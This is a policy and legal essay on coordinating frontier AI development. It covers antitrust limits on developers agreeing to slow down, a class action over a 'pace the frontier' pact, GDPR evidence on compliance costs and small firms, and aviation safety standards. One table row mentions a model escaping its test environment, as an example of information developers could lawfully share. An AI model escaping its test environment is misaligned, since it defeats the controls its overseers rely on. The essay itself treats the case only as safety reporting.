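The pressure to join depends on the size of the members' markets. Suppose a developer keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, and meeting the standards would cost it 5% of revenue. If its home state joins, it keeps 15%. If the state stays out, the developer avoids the cost but loses its sales in member countries, so it makes more profit only if those countries provide less than a quarter of its revenue.

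Competitors within the certified group would bear similar duties, but the group's wider effect on competition would depend on who was outside it. Without the United States, members would have to give up the models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google or suspend their own rule. If China stayed out, they would have to stop start-ups from building on the best open-weight models. That would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer cannot see which model helped to design a product. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Certification would therefore burden members least if the first standards were narrow enough for both Washington and Beijing to accept, such as tests for help with biological weapons.

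## Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

Unlike shared tests, an agreement to slow down limits how fast developers can improve their models, and competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back the products they compete on. If developers may not make such an agreement themselves, a coordinated slowdown needs some authority from government, which would strengthen the case for a binding rule.

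### The American and European prohibitions

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law of 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section in two main ways (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). They usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition. If the defendant then shows a benefit to competition, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

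A company can therefore offer a justification for its agreement only under the rule of reason. If it guesses wrong, the Justice Department can prosecute its executives, who face up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit "technical development", a phrase that describes a slowdown more directly than anything in the Sherman Act. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks this rule up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

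Unlike section 1, Article 101 has a written exception. An agreement is lawful if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to the benefit.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

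In 1999 the Commission applied the exception to an agreement by nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. AI developers could cite this decision, but they would have to prove their own case, and a lower risk of disaster is much harder to measure than a saving in electricity. The washing-machine makers also kept competing to build better machines, while a slowdown would limit that kind of competition between AI developers.

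European law gives developers no equivalent of the waiver that Amodei wants in the United States. The Commission stopped taking applications for individual exemptions in 2004, and companies now have to judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions for an exemption. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) is therefore nearly right that "Europe has nobody to ask", although the Commission can still issue informal guidance letters on new legal questions.

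### Why a delay resembles a limit on output

Cartels usually limit output by making fewer goods, which raises the price of each one. Developers that delayed their improvements could sell as many subscriptions as before, but each would be worth less.

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and the next model would be worth an extra $5 a month to each subscriber. If all the leading developers agree to release their next models six months late, each subscriber loses $30 of value even though the price stays at $20. Across 10 million subscribers, the loss is $300 million, and a court that trebled it would award $900 million. Without the agreement, a developer that delayed its model would have lost customers to rivals that released on time.

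*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a coordinated pause as an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court that saw it as an output restriction would find it illegal per se. That outcome is not certain, because courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to unfamiliar arrangements, or to industries such as sports leagues, where competitors must agree on some rules for the product to exist.

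The risk also depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other developers pause work on similar models. Felstead assesses four versions of it:

- **Each developer decides alone, under public pressure.** There is little risk, because section 1 covers only agreements.
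- **The developers sign a contract to pause.** The risk is considerable, because they have agreed to restrict what they develop and supply.
- **Each developer signs separately with the same auditor.** This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- **A law requires the pause.** Obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

OpenAI's decision to pause some training in September would carry the least legal risk if the company made it alone. A pause by one company does little to slow the race, though, and the features that would make a joint pause work also increase the legal risk. Felstead observes that commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for cheating all help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms hold back more easily when they can monitor each other, but a lawyer would advise those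 firms to do less monitoring.

### The engineers' safety defence

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price by forbidding them to discuss fees until a client had chosen them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

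The Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not decide whether low bids produced dangerous buildings. Congress had already decided, in passing the Act, that competition gives better results, so a defendant could not argue that competition itself was harmful in its industry. The Court added that industries should take such arguments to Congress, which can grant an exemption.

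A developer that says "we agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous" is making nearly the same argument as the engineers. It could try to distinguish the case by pointing out that a collapsed building mostly harms people who use it, whereas an AI disaster could harm millions who never bought anything. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable for that reason, but protecting bystanders is still not a benefit to competition. The developer would do better to argue that customers buy more AI when they trust it, so common safety rules enlarge the market. This is close to Balakrishnan's claim that rules give people the confidence to move faster. The argument works well for a common test but poorly for a six-month halt, since customers could get the trustworthy product only after the halt ended.

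### The exemption request and the official replies

The idea of an antitrust exemption reached Congress before most of the public argument about it. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The exemption had not become law by mid-September.

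Amodei then published his essay on pacing, which plaintiffs later dated to 12 September. He wrote that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Altman supported the call and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Two days after the essay, he said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, confirmed that the company was already working with Anthropic and Google. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the work had been under way for several weeks.

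These statements do not show that anything unlawful happened. Three companies can spend several weeks comparing test methods without discussing how fast to train models. But Altman was publicly answering a proposal to slow down, and its author had already written that parts of it might need legal permission.

The first official reply came on 15 September from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. Speaking at Georgetown University, he said that when companies ask Washington for regulations and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they wanted barriers to entry to protect their position, and everyone should be "deeply suspicious". Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic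 and deferred to President Trump on AI policy.

The administration has also dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reports that AI companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's essay asked for something narrower. Developers exempted only to discuss test results would still compete on speed, while an exemption for a slowdown would let them stop competing on speed.

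Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable when the same companies would write the regulations and enjoy the exemption. It is weaker when a legislature writes the rule, because regulation can partly replace an exemption. If a law ordered every frontier developer to slow down, the developers would not need permission to agree to do so.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Three days after Ferguson spoke, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for Northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies violated section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that this will make paid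 AI subscriptions worth less. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The case rests almost entirely on executives' public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in the complaint. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance, and they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite the talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and the engineers' case means they do not need to.

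Under antitrust law, an agreement need not be signed or secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had each received the same letter naming all of them and then acted on its proposal. It was enough that each took part knowing that the plan included the others' cooperation. *Buist* is strongest on this point.

It has at least three weaknesses. The first is that the companies may not have agreed to anything definite. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, because rivals often behave alike without one. "We will also admit outside evaluators" is not a promise to train more slowly, and Lehane's several weeks of work may have concerned only safety research. The plaintiffs also need such facts for each defendant, and a statement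 by OpenAI about Google is weaker evidence against Google than one by Google itself.

Proving a loss may be even harder. The plaintiffs sued six days after the date they give for the essay, so a slowdown had had little time to delay anything. To win damages, they would have to show which improvements would otherwise have arrived, when, and what they were worth. An injunction requires less proof because a court can grant one to prevent a threatened loss.

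The law also protects requests to government, so the companies may lobby Congress for a waiver even if they hope to weaken competition. The Supreme Court applied this principle in the *Pennington* coal case. The same decision allows a judge to admit lobbying as evidence of what a company intended, so a jury might still hear about the request.

When Stan wrote on 20 September, the complaint was two days old and no judge had ruled on it. The usual next step is a motion to dismiss, where the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. If *Buist* survived that motion, the plaintiffs could demand internal emails, which might supply the private evidence that was lacking.

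### Guidance instead of an exemption

On 17 November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which antitrust experts discuss whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most resisted a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. Some thought existing law was enough. One of these experts preferred that government regulate AI directly, and another suggested a standard-setting organisation.

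Several experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert wanted the replies to be "prompt (!)" and warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Supreme Court considered an example in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 new members to keep plastic conduit out of its code, and won the vote 394 to 390.

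Another expert objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because doing so conflicts with the engineers' case and could let agencies excuse a cartel for whatever social goal was popular at the time. That expert preferred guidance to an exemption because an agency can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

*Buist* shows a weakness of guidance. A letter from the Justice Department describes what the department plans to do, but it doesn't bind a subscriber in Florida or a state attorney general. It could largely reassure companies about sharing test methods, which few people would sue over. But if companies agreed to slow down, it would leave them exposed to the same kind of lawsuit they already face.

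Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and instead propose a structure for AI safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because existing legal routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Both positions are persuasive for safety talks, but the engineers' case remains an obstacle if the talks end in a private promise to slow down.

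### Carmakers and pollution controls

Governments on both sides of the Atlantic have accused carmakers of agreeing to hold back a technology. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies shared patents without charge and allegedly agreed that none of them would try to get ahead of the others.

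Under one of the alleged agreements, the carmakers would tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June 1964 the state approved four devices from other manufacturers, which triggered a legal requirement to fit controls. This outside competition exposed the delay, because the carmakers then found that they could have their own devices ready for the 1966 model year.

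The 1969 case ended that October in a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The carmakers admitted nothing, but they accepted a ban on joint delay and had to give anyone who asked a free license to their existing pollution-control patents.

In the European case, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel cars' exhaust by spraying it with a urea solution called AdBlue. A larger AdBlue tank allows more cleaning between refills. From 2009 to 2014, the companies coordinated their tank sizes and assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

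In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted their part and settled. The Commission had never punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, and it cut the fines by 20% because the question was new. It also told the companies which joint work was acceptable, such as agreeing on a standard opening for AdBlue tanks and quality standards for the fluid.

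In both cases, the companies held back a safer product, while AI developers would be holding back one they consider dangerous. This is a large moral difference, and it may persuade a regulator not to bring a case. It helps less as a legal argument, because the governments objected to reduced competition in development, and a pact to slow AI would also reduce it. Both cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on a safety defence.

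The carmakers' agreement in the European case was illegal even though they still met the legal minimum. Similarly, if a treaty required 30 days of testing, developers could all test for 30 days without breaking competition law, but they could not agree not to test for longer.

### One slowdown in three legal forms

Suppose four developers stop training models above a certain capability threshold for six months. The effect on customers is the same whoever ordered the halt, but the legal position depends heavily on who ordered it.

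| | Private pact | Government-supervised voluntary agreement | Statute implementing a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The developers | The developers, with officials' approval | The legislature or a regulator |
| May a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | No |
| US law | Probably a limit on output, and perhaps illegal per se | The same, unless an act of Congress gives a defence | Obeying is lawful |
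| EU law | Probably a restriction of technical development, unless the developers prove the exception | The same, because officials' encouragement is no defence | Obeying is lawful if the law leaves no choice |
| Main remaining risk | Prosecution and damages | Steps beyond what officials approved, and lawsuits abroad | Private deals that go beyond the law |

Government approval does not give companies immunity from antitrust law unless Congress has provided for it. In the 1930s, American oil companies jointly bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence mostly avoids this problem because it sets no limit on the speed of AI development.

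Congress has sometimes allowed rivals to coordinate. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence, and gives companies that follow an approved plan a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition could not achieve the same purpose. Federal officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The law is meant to increase production in an emergency, and it isn't clear that it would cover an agreement between AI developers to slow down.

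Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by dealing with the government one at a time. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet tougher emissions limits than the federal government wanted. The Justice Department investigated whether the carmakers had agreed among themselves, and closed the investigation in 2020 without bringing a case. AI developers could make separate promises to a regulator, as long as no promise depended on the others. That condition would defeat much of the purpose, since most developers will slow down only if their rivals do.

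Under a statute, each developer would stop because the law requires it and would need no promise from the others. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because complying with a legal mandate is plainly not a conspiracy, but also the least likely in the near term. A treaty alone would usually not be enough, because its duties apply to companies through national law. Developers that coordinated after a treaty was ratified but before the statute was in place would face much the same legal risk as parties to a private agreement.

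### What immunity remains uncertain

A statute that named a capability threshold would be much safer legally than one that ordered developers to agree on a threshold. An Italian law had required match manufacturers to join a consortium that divided production among them. In 2003 the European Court of Justice held that the national competition authority must disregard such a law, although the authority could not punish companies for what the law had previously forced them to do.

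American states face a similar problem. North Carolina let a board made up mostly of practising dentists regulate dentistry, and the board told people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court denied the board antitrust immunity in 2015 because the state had not actively supervised it. If California let a panel of frontier developers decide when each new model could be released, the panel would probably need active state supervision to be immune. This is a legal reason for a public body to set the limit, in addition to Karpf's objection to letting companies design their own restraint.

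A treaty would also raise the question of how one country's courts treat another country's orders. American buyers sued Chinese exporters of vitamin C for fixing prices, and the exporters replied that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. The buyers won about $147 million in 2013, but after eight years of appeals an American court dismissed the case out of respect for China's law. A Chinese developer that slowed down on its government's orders might eventually win on the same grounds, but a treaty could spare it years of litigation by requiring each member's competition law to recognise the other members' limits.

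### Exchanges that would stay unlawful

An exemption for safety work would not need to cover ordinary business. An article in Lawfare suggests modelling a new law on the antitrust exemption Congress passed in 2015, which let companies share warnings about cyber threats and ways to defend against them. That law expressly did not permit price-fixing, market division, boycotts, or the exchange of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

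Applied to AI developers, the same division would look roughly like this.

| Subject | Likely position | Safer way to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for testing dangerous capabilities | Usually lawful to share | Publish them, so that small developers can use them too |
| A report that a model escaped its test environment | Usually lawful to share | Leave out customers' names and product plans |
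| The date of the next release | Dangerous to share, and unlawful to agree on | Tell only the regulator |
| Prices, including a minimum price to pay for safety work | Unlawful to agree on | Each developer sets its own |
| Which developer will serve which customers | Unlawful to agree on | None |

Good intentions would not make the agreements in the last two rows lawful. In Felstead's example, two developers promise not to undercut each other's prices so that both can afford safety research. A court could condemn that as ordinary price-fixing without considering how they spent the money.

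Release dates are the hardest to separate from safety work, because a slowdown is largely an agreement about timing. Under a statute, the regulator could tell all developers at once when the six-month halt ends, and each would then decide by itself when to launch. The statute would not protect two developers who privately arranged to launch a month apart so that each had customers' attention to itself.

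## Whether compliance costs drive out smaller firms

A statute can protect developers from antitrust suits and still weaken competition if smaller firms cannot afford to obey it. AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured whether this happens. The best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers businesses of every size that handle EU residents' personal data. It took effect on 25 May 2018, two years after the EU passed it, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

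### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites rely on outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics or video. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors directly, so researchers can see which ones a site uses. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France.

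In the week after the law took effect, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4, and sites tended to keep the biggest ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and then dropped one, dropped the rival's 98.9% of the time.

To measure concentration, the researchers squared each vendor's percentage share of the market and added up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000 on this index, and a market split equally between two firms scores 5,000. The table gives the results for all vendors and for five categories.

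| Vendors | Index before the law | Change after one week | Change by end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Privacy compliance | 3,925 | +4.9% | +56.5% |

The index rose by 17% overall, which was only 25 points on a scale where American regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated above 2,500. Google and Facebook account for all of the increase. Among the other vendors, the index fell by 6%.

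The researchers could only compare the same sites before and after the deadline. They had no control group, because websites outside Europe also have European visitors and may have changed their practices too. The comparison is fairly convincing for the first week. Three quarters of the drop in vendors happened within two days of the deadline, and concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably used personal data but by only 6% among the rest. The December figures are less reliable, because the use of vendors had already been growing by about 6% a year and other things had time to change.

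The effect lasted about half a year, though advertising stayed somewhat more concentrated. Weak enforcement may be one reason it faded. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw others do so without penalty. The effect might have lasted longer if the law had been strictly enforced.

### Rules that helped newcomers

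Some firms in the same data gained. Websites' use of privacy-compliance vendors, which supply consent notices and similar tools, more than doubled by the end of 2018. Johnson and colleagues added 17 of these vendors' domains by hand because their classification predated the law and left out new entrants. In the few cases where a site dropped either TrustArc, the previous leader, or a rival and kept the other, it always kept the rival. This new market then became much more concentrated, so the law helped some newcomers but did not produce a market of many small firms.

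Open banking is a clearer case of regulation that encouraged entry. It lets customers share their bank records with other companies, which may then offer them loans or advice. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (2024), by Tania Babina and colleagues, found that investment in financial technology firms rose after governments adopted open banking policies. Governments were more likely to adopt them where consumers already trusted these firms, so some of the investment might have come anyway. Unlike a safety rule, open banking is also meant to take an advantage away from established banks. A testing rule would do something similar only if it included a provision for newcomers, such as requiring leading developers to publish their test methods.

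### The apps that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter before the GDPR took effect, and 600,000 left in the quarter when it did. By the end of 2018, the number of available apps had fallen by about a third, and the number of new apps per quarter by about half.

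The app exits are hard to attribute to the GDPR. According to a critique from the University of Oxford (2022), Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time, and the store lost 116,654 apps in a single day almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which the law also covered, saw no comparable drop.

Janßen and colleagues compared apps by European developers with others. In the year after the law, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps by developers in six distant countries, including India and Japan, depending on the country. They attribute this similarity to the law's reach beyond Europe, but a worldwide purge by Google would produce the same pattern. Google's removals could also explain their other evidence. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter, but Google was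 also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy. The departing apps had received few updates, as one would expect if Google removed them for being outdated.

The fall in new apps is better evidence, because entry also halved on Apple's store, where Google's purge cannot explain it. The researchers often discovered apps months after launch, which made entry in the most recent quarters look lower than it was. When they corrected for this by comparing groups of apps at the same age, they still found a 47% fall in entry. Entry was lower again in 2020, at about 60,000 apps a quarter on Google's store. But it had started falling before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were planning ahead, as the researchers argue, or because the app market was maturing.

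Developers' own accounts suggest a real but smaller effect. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey did not include developers who had already quit the business, so it may understate the effect. The apps that left around the time of the law had accounted for only 3.3% of usage on average. Because one developer can own many apps, the loss of a third of apps does not mean that a third of firms closed.

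### Which developers current AI laws cover

The main AI laws are meant to spare small firms, but in different ways. The three American state laws set thresholds for both computing power and revenue, while the EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold for these duties.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data. Above the threshold, also evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
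| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, and incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, except universities doing research | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus registration and a share of the state's costs | January 2027 |
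| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

The EU presumes that models above 10²⁵ operations belong in the stricter category, but the Commission can also place a model below that threshold there (European Commission, 2025). Developers must notify the EU's AI Office when a model qualifies (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*).

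A start-up that trained a model using about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly as many as GPT-4, would face the EU's extra duties whatever its revenue, but none of the duties in the three state laws. If it used more than 10²⁶ operations, the state laws would apply in part. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a frontier developer with low revenue must still publish a short report on each model and report critical safety incidents. It need not publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, even if it has rich investors.

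The large developers must also report on risks from models they have not released. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains that in all three states, they must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models every three months. The laws define this as a risk that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

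Start-ups that adapt other companies' models are mostly outside the state laws. A firm counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power. A firm that downloads a large open-weight model and trains it a little further does not qualify.

KPMG thinks that only a few companies meet the thresholds now but that the number could grow rapidly by 2030. The states will review their definitions every year.

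### What compliance might cost

The most detailed estimate is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. It estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which was stricter than the other versions then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the estimate includes €362,500 for five extra staff to run internal tests for three months, €101,162 for outside evaluators, and €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system. The totals below are sums of its figures.

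| Training computation | Investment in the model | Compliance | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

These figures support the critics' point about fixed costs. Between the smallest and largest model, investment grows 33-fold but compliance costs grow less than twofold. Compliance therefore takes a share of the budget about 19 times as large for the smallest model, though the share is small in every row.

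The Future Society, which favoured stricter rules, charged the full price of the chips to a single model, although a company can reuse them for the next one. This makes compliance look like a smaller share of the total cost. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model with 10²⁵ operations costs only tens of millions of euros. If training cost €30 million, compliance would add about 3.3%.

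A critic of regulation also arrived at a low figure. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used several language models to estimate the work that the RAISE Act would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000, which is at most 0.11% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million. Using language models for this is a weak method, as the wide range suggests, and the estimates use the bill's text from before New York amended it.

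Both estimates are far below the $20 million a year in the earlier illustration, but they could be too low for a developer that releases several models a year. The Future Society's figures are per model, so a company that released five of its largest models in a year would pay about €7 million. Neither estimate covers the Illinois audits. If an audit cost ten times as much as the Future Society's most expensive outside evaluation, it would equal about 1% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold.

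Both estimates also leave out lost sales. These matter little under the state laws, which let a developer publish its report on the day it releases the model, but they would matter much more under the kind of rule that Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want, which would require a model to pass independent tests before release. A developer that earns $500 million a year takes in about $42 million a month, so a delay of a few weeks could easily cost it more than all the paperwork.

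Laws that cover ordinary companies can have a different pattern of costs, with a small cost for each firm but a large total. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines California's official estimate for new rules under its consumer privacy law. Officials expected a risk assessment to take each firm 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. If the rules applied to all 52,326 businesses that the privacy law covers, many of which would be small, the total would be about $354 million.

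### Computing power as the larger barrier

At the frontier, computing power is a larger barrier than compliance. *SB 53 FAQs* puts a training run at California's threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars, which it calls prohibitively expensive for early-stage start-ups. The Future Society's estimate for a model of that size is far higher, at about €2 billion, probably in large part because it includes buying the chips. Even at the lower figure, if training costs $80 million and compliance costs $1.5 million, training is more than 50 times as expensive. A new developer also has to pay for researchers, failed experiments, and another training run when its rivals improve.

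For companies that don't train large models, compliance could cost many times more than computing. A start-up might spend $50,000 adapting an open-weight model for law firms, while even the smallest compliance bill in the table is about €820,000. Current rules mostly avoid this problem. The EU's basic duties for general-purpose models do not include the quality management system that makes up about €330,000 of the Future Society's estimate. A treaty that dropped the thresholds, or that national governments applied without them, would create a barrier where there is little today.

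Cheaper computing would also make compliance larger relative to the cost of training. If the price of a training run halved every two years, the $80 million run would cost $20 million after four years, and the same $1.5 million of compliance would rise from about 2% of the training cost to 7.5%. The revenue threshold would protect new entrants from most of this increase, at least in the three American states.

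### From privacy law to frontier AI

The GDPR studies could detect small effects because they covered thousands of websites and millions of apps. If the three leading AI companies split their market equally, the concentration index would be 3,333, and it would rise to 5,000 if one of them left. That increase would be far larger than any the GDPR caused, but researchers could hardly tell from a single departure whether the company left because of regulation, because it ran out of money, or because it fell behind its competitors.

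The GDPR also affected small vendors partly through their customers. Websites dropped small vendors, perhaps because larger ones offered a better product or seemed legally safer, and the small vendors' own compliance costs may have played no part. Frontier AI laws place most duties on the developer, so a hospital that buys from a small developer does not break the law if that developer fails to publish a safety framework. If a treaty made business customers responsible for the models they use, many would probably choose the best-known supplier, and the GDPR evidence would be much more relevant.

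The GDPR also differs from testing and reporting duties because it restricted personal data, which many advertising vendors and free apps depend on for income. Testing and reporting duties do not take away anything a developer needs to build its product, but a ban on open weights would. The GDPR is therefore a better guide to such a ban than to a testing rule.

The evidence applies best to companies that build applications on other firms' models. Like app developers, these companies are numerous and often small, and their success is hard to predict. Janßen and colleagues found that after the GDPR, the number of new apps fell by 47%, and usage of each group of newly launched apps fell by 45% relative to the size of the market. The missing apps would therefore have been about as popular, on average, as those that did appear. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell a little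 less, by 40%, so developers could predict success to some extent. If a rule discouraged AI start-ups on a similar scale, customers could lose many useful products even if every frontier developer stayed in business.

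## Whether common safety standards leave room for rivalry: aviation and banking

Airlines and banks have competed across borders under common safety rules for decades, so they provide a much longer record than privacy law does. Aviation's rules rest on a binding treaty, the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which 52 states signed in Chicago in December 1944. Banking's rules come from a committee in Basel, Switzerland, whose decisions are not binding until national regulators adopt them. Aviation is especially useful evidence because governments first suppressed competition between airlines and later allowed it, while the safety rules stayed in place.

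### How the Chicago Convention sets standards

The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on subjects such as pilot licences, airworthiness and accident investigation. Most of them are in annexes to the treaty, which the members can change without ratifying anything:

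1. A commission of technical experts recommends a new standard.
2. ICAO's Council, made up of 36 elected states, adopts it by a two-thirds vote, so 24 states are enough.
3. The standard takes effect within three months, or later if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all members object first. That would now take 97 states.
4. A state that does not intend to comply must notify ICAO immediately, and ICAO tells the other members.

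Lawyers call the last step filing a difference. A state can do this without anyone's permission. According to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, the duty to notify covers standards but not recommended practices.

A state can set aviation standards below ICAO's minimum at home, but it may lose valuable recognition abroad. Members are obliged to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as that minimum. An aircraft that fails an airworthiness standard must carry a list of its failures, and it may not fly to another country without that country's permission.

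When countries recognize each other's airworthiness certificates, airlines also spend less to compete. An airline that flies to thirty countries needs one certificate for each aircraft instead of thirty, which helps new airlines as much as old ones.

### American checks on foreign regulators

The reliability of a safety certificate depends on the regulator that issued it. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether other countries enforce ICAO's standards. Under its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the FAA assesses a country's regulator, not its individual airlines, on eight elements, including the country's aviation laws, the training of inspectors and how the regulator resolves safety problems. The FAA puts countries that pass in Category 1 and those that fail in Category 2.

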